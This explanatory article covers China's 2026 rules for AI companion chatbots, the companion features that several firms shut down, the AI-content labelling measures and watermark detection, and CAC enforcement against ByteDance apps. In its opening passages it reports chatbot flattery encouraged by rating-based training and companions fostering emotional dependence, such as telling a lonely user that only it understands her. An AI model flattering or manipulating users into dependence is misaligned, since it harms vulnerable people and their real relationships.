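Most Chinese content rules restrict what a chatbot may write about, but one of the companion rules also restricts how it writes. Article 8 forbids "excessively pandering to users" (the translation used in *Love, Simulated*, Roeingh, 2026) where this makes them emotionally dependent and damages their relationships with real people. A companion chatbot could break this rule without mentioning a banned subject, for example by repeatedly telling a lonely user that only it understands her.

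Companies may find this rule hard to follow. Training on people's ratings can encourage flattery, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. A companion app also earns more when users stay longer. The rules don't say how much agreement is excessive, and a regulator would have to read weeks of conversation to see whether someone had become dependent. A keyword list wouldn't help, because "I missed you" may be harmless in one chat and part of a pattern of manipulation in another.

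The final text also gives companies more chat data for improving their companions. The draft barred them from training models on users' chats without separate consent. The final text requires that consent only for chats containing sensitive personal information, although other privacy laws still apply.

Legal scholars have criticised the rules' vague boundaries. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the rules' impact would depend on whether they covered only companion apps or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes ordinary assistants, but an assistant can become a companion if a user regularly confides in it. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, think the definition still needs work and the rules should distinguish between companies that serve users directly and those that supply them. They also want the rules to consider a user's mental state,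 since a depressed adult may be more vulnerable than a cheerful teenager.

### What happened to the companions in July 2026

The companies behind several large chatbots closed their companion features instead of adapting them. Tencent closed Yuanbao's on 30 June, and Alibaba closed Qwen's on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which specialises in AI characters. Roeingh reports that some people lost characters they had talked to for years, including imitations of dead relatives.

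Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, according to Fortune (2026). Others tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old conversations to other apps. This might recover a character's history and way of talking, but another model will continue the conversation differently.

Adults therefore lost services that the rules allow them to have. One likely reason is that a general chatbot has users of all ages and can't reliably tell who is under 18. Closing the feature for everyone, or moving it to a separate app with its own checks, is easier than risking offering a partner to a child. Roeingh also points out that companies had to decide for themselves what distinguishes a companion from an assistant. The shutdowns go beyond what the law requires more clearly than most political refusals do, because the law states plainly who may not use the service.

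The checks on the remaining apps are weak. Maoxiang's privacy policy allows the app to require age verification but doesn't commit it to doing so, and minors can borrow an adult's identity card number. Teenagers may still find a virtual boyfriend, while adults who follow the rules have fewer to choose from. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fortune that she doubted the rules would do much to derail the companion business, because companies were working on alternatives.

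Some observers link the rules to China's falling birth rate and suspect that officials want young people to look for real partners. This might help explain the concern about users' relationships, but it doesn't explain the ban on virtual partners well, since that ban applies to minors. Officials also had a more obvious reason to act, since over 20% of the more than 8,500 minors in a survey cited by Roeingh showed signs of dependence on AI.

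### How the labels work

Companion services have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Separate rules cover machine-made content that reaches people who never used the chatbot. In a well-known example, Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, seemed to complain about traffic and holidays and insult people in fake recordings that were viewed more than 120 million times, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

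In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) and three other agencies issued measures on labelling, which took effect on 1 September that year. A national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical details. It is compulsory, unlike the safety standard for filing, which has a "T" in its number to show that it is voluntary.

The measures require two kinds of label, "explicit" and "implicit" in ETO AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. For text, it can be a short notice at the beginning, middle or end, or a notice beside the text in the chat window. It must state that AI generated or synthesised the content. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the standard also governs the label's format, position, colour and clarity.

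The implicit label is in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the visible content. It records that the content is machine-made, which company's service produced it, and a reference number. It can also hold security codes that help detect changes to the label or the content. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* shows that companies offering their models through an API count as providers, as they do under the Interim Measures.

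### One article from chatbot to platform

Suppose a travel blogger asks Wenxin Yiyan for an article about winter in Harbin. Baidu must display a visible notice with the answer or next to it. If the blogger downloads the article as a document, Baidu must put a visible label in the file and a hidden one in its metadata. A service that offers a button for copying or exporting text must also include the visible label in the copied or exported text.

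The blogger then uploads the document to a social media platform. The platform has to check the metadata and label the post according to what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label | AI generated the content |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI was involved | AI may have generated the content |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that AI generated the content |

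In each case, the platform adds its own name and reference number to the metadata so investigators can trace where the post appeared. It must also give users a way to declare AI content, and the blogger must use it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

The blogger may, however, ask Baidu for a version without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. Baidu can agree if its user agreement makes clear that the blogger is responsible for labelling the article, and it must keep records of the request for at least six months. Visible labels are compulsory only for services that could confuse the public, including chatbots and writing tools that imitate a human author. A company that uses AI only internally does not have to label the results.

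### Why labels come off plain text

This system works best for files such as pictures and videos. A travel blogger, however, will probably paste the article into the platform's text box, and pasted plain text has no metadata, so the hidden label is lost. The blogger can leave out the visible notice by not copying the last line. Unless the blogger declares that AI wrote the article, the platform can only guess from the style, and may wrongly label a human writer's work as suspected AI content.

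A company could instead hide a watermark in the words themselves, which the measures encourage but do not require. In one common method, before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key to pick half the vocabulary and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can later detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 would be favoured, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If a watermark raises the share to 70%, about 140 would be favoured, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the average for human writing and very unlikely to happen by chance.

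If the blogger rewrites half the article, the expected number falls to 120, only 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A platform that treated every text at that level as machine-written would wrongly flag about 2,300 of every million human-written posts of this length. Shorter texts are even harder to identify, and paraphrasing the article with a second model could remove most of the signal. The platform would also need the key of every company whose chatbot its users might have used.

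The same difficulty arises in the European Union, which has a similar labelling duty. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that companies can't comply with that duty just by adding labels at the end. When people repeatedly edit machine-written text, nobody can keep track of which parts came from the machine. If the blogger keeps Wenxin Yiyan's outline, writes new paragraphs and asks the chatbot to polish them, readers can learn little from a single label about who wrote what.

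### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC has begun to punish companies for missing labels. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* records that on 12 February 2026 it concluded investigations into several platforms where unlabelled AI content had spread. In April the CAC turned to three ByteDance products that people use to make AI content: the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina abroad) and the character app Maoxiang.

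Inspectors had found that the three did not label AI content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The CAC said they had broken the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures as well as the labelling rules (TechNode, 2026). Regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems and issued warnings. They also penalised the individuals responsible (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*), but Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

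Jianying and Jimeng mainly produce pictures and video, which are easier to label than text and can make more convincing fakes. Maoxiang is the only one of the three built around written conversation. Less than three months after the CAC punished Maoxiang, Doubao began sending its companion users there.
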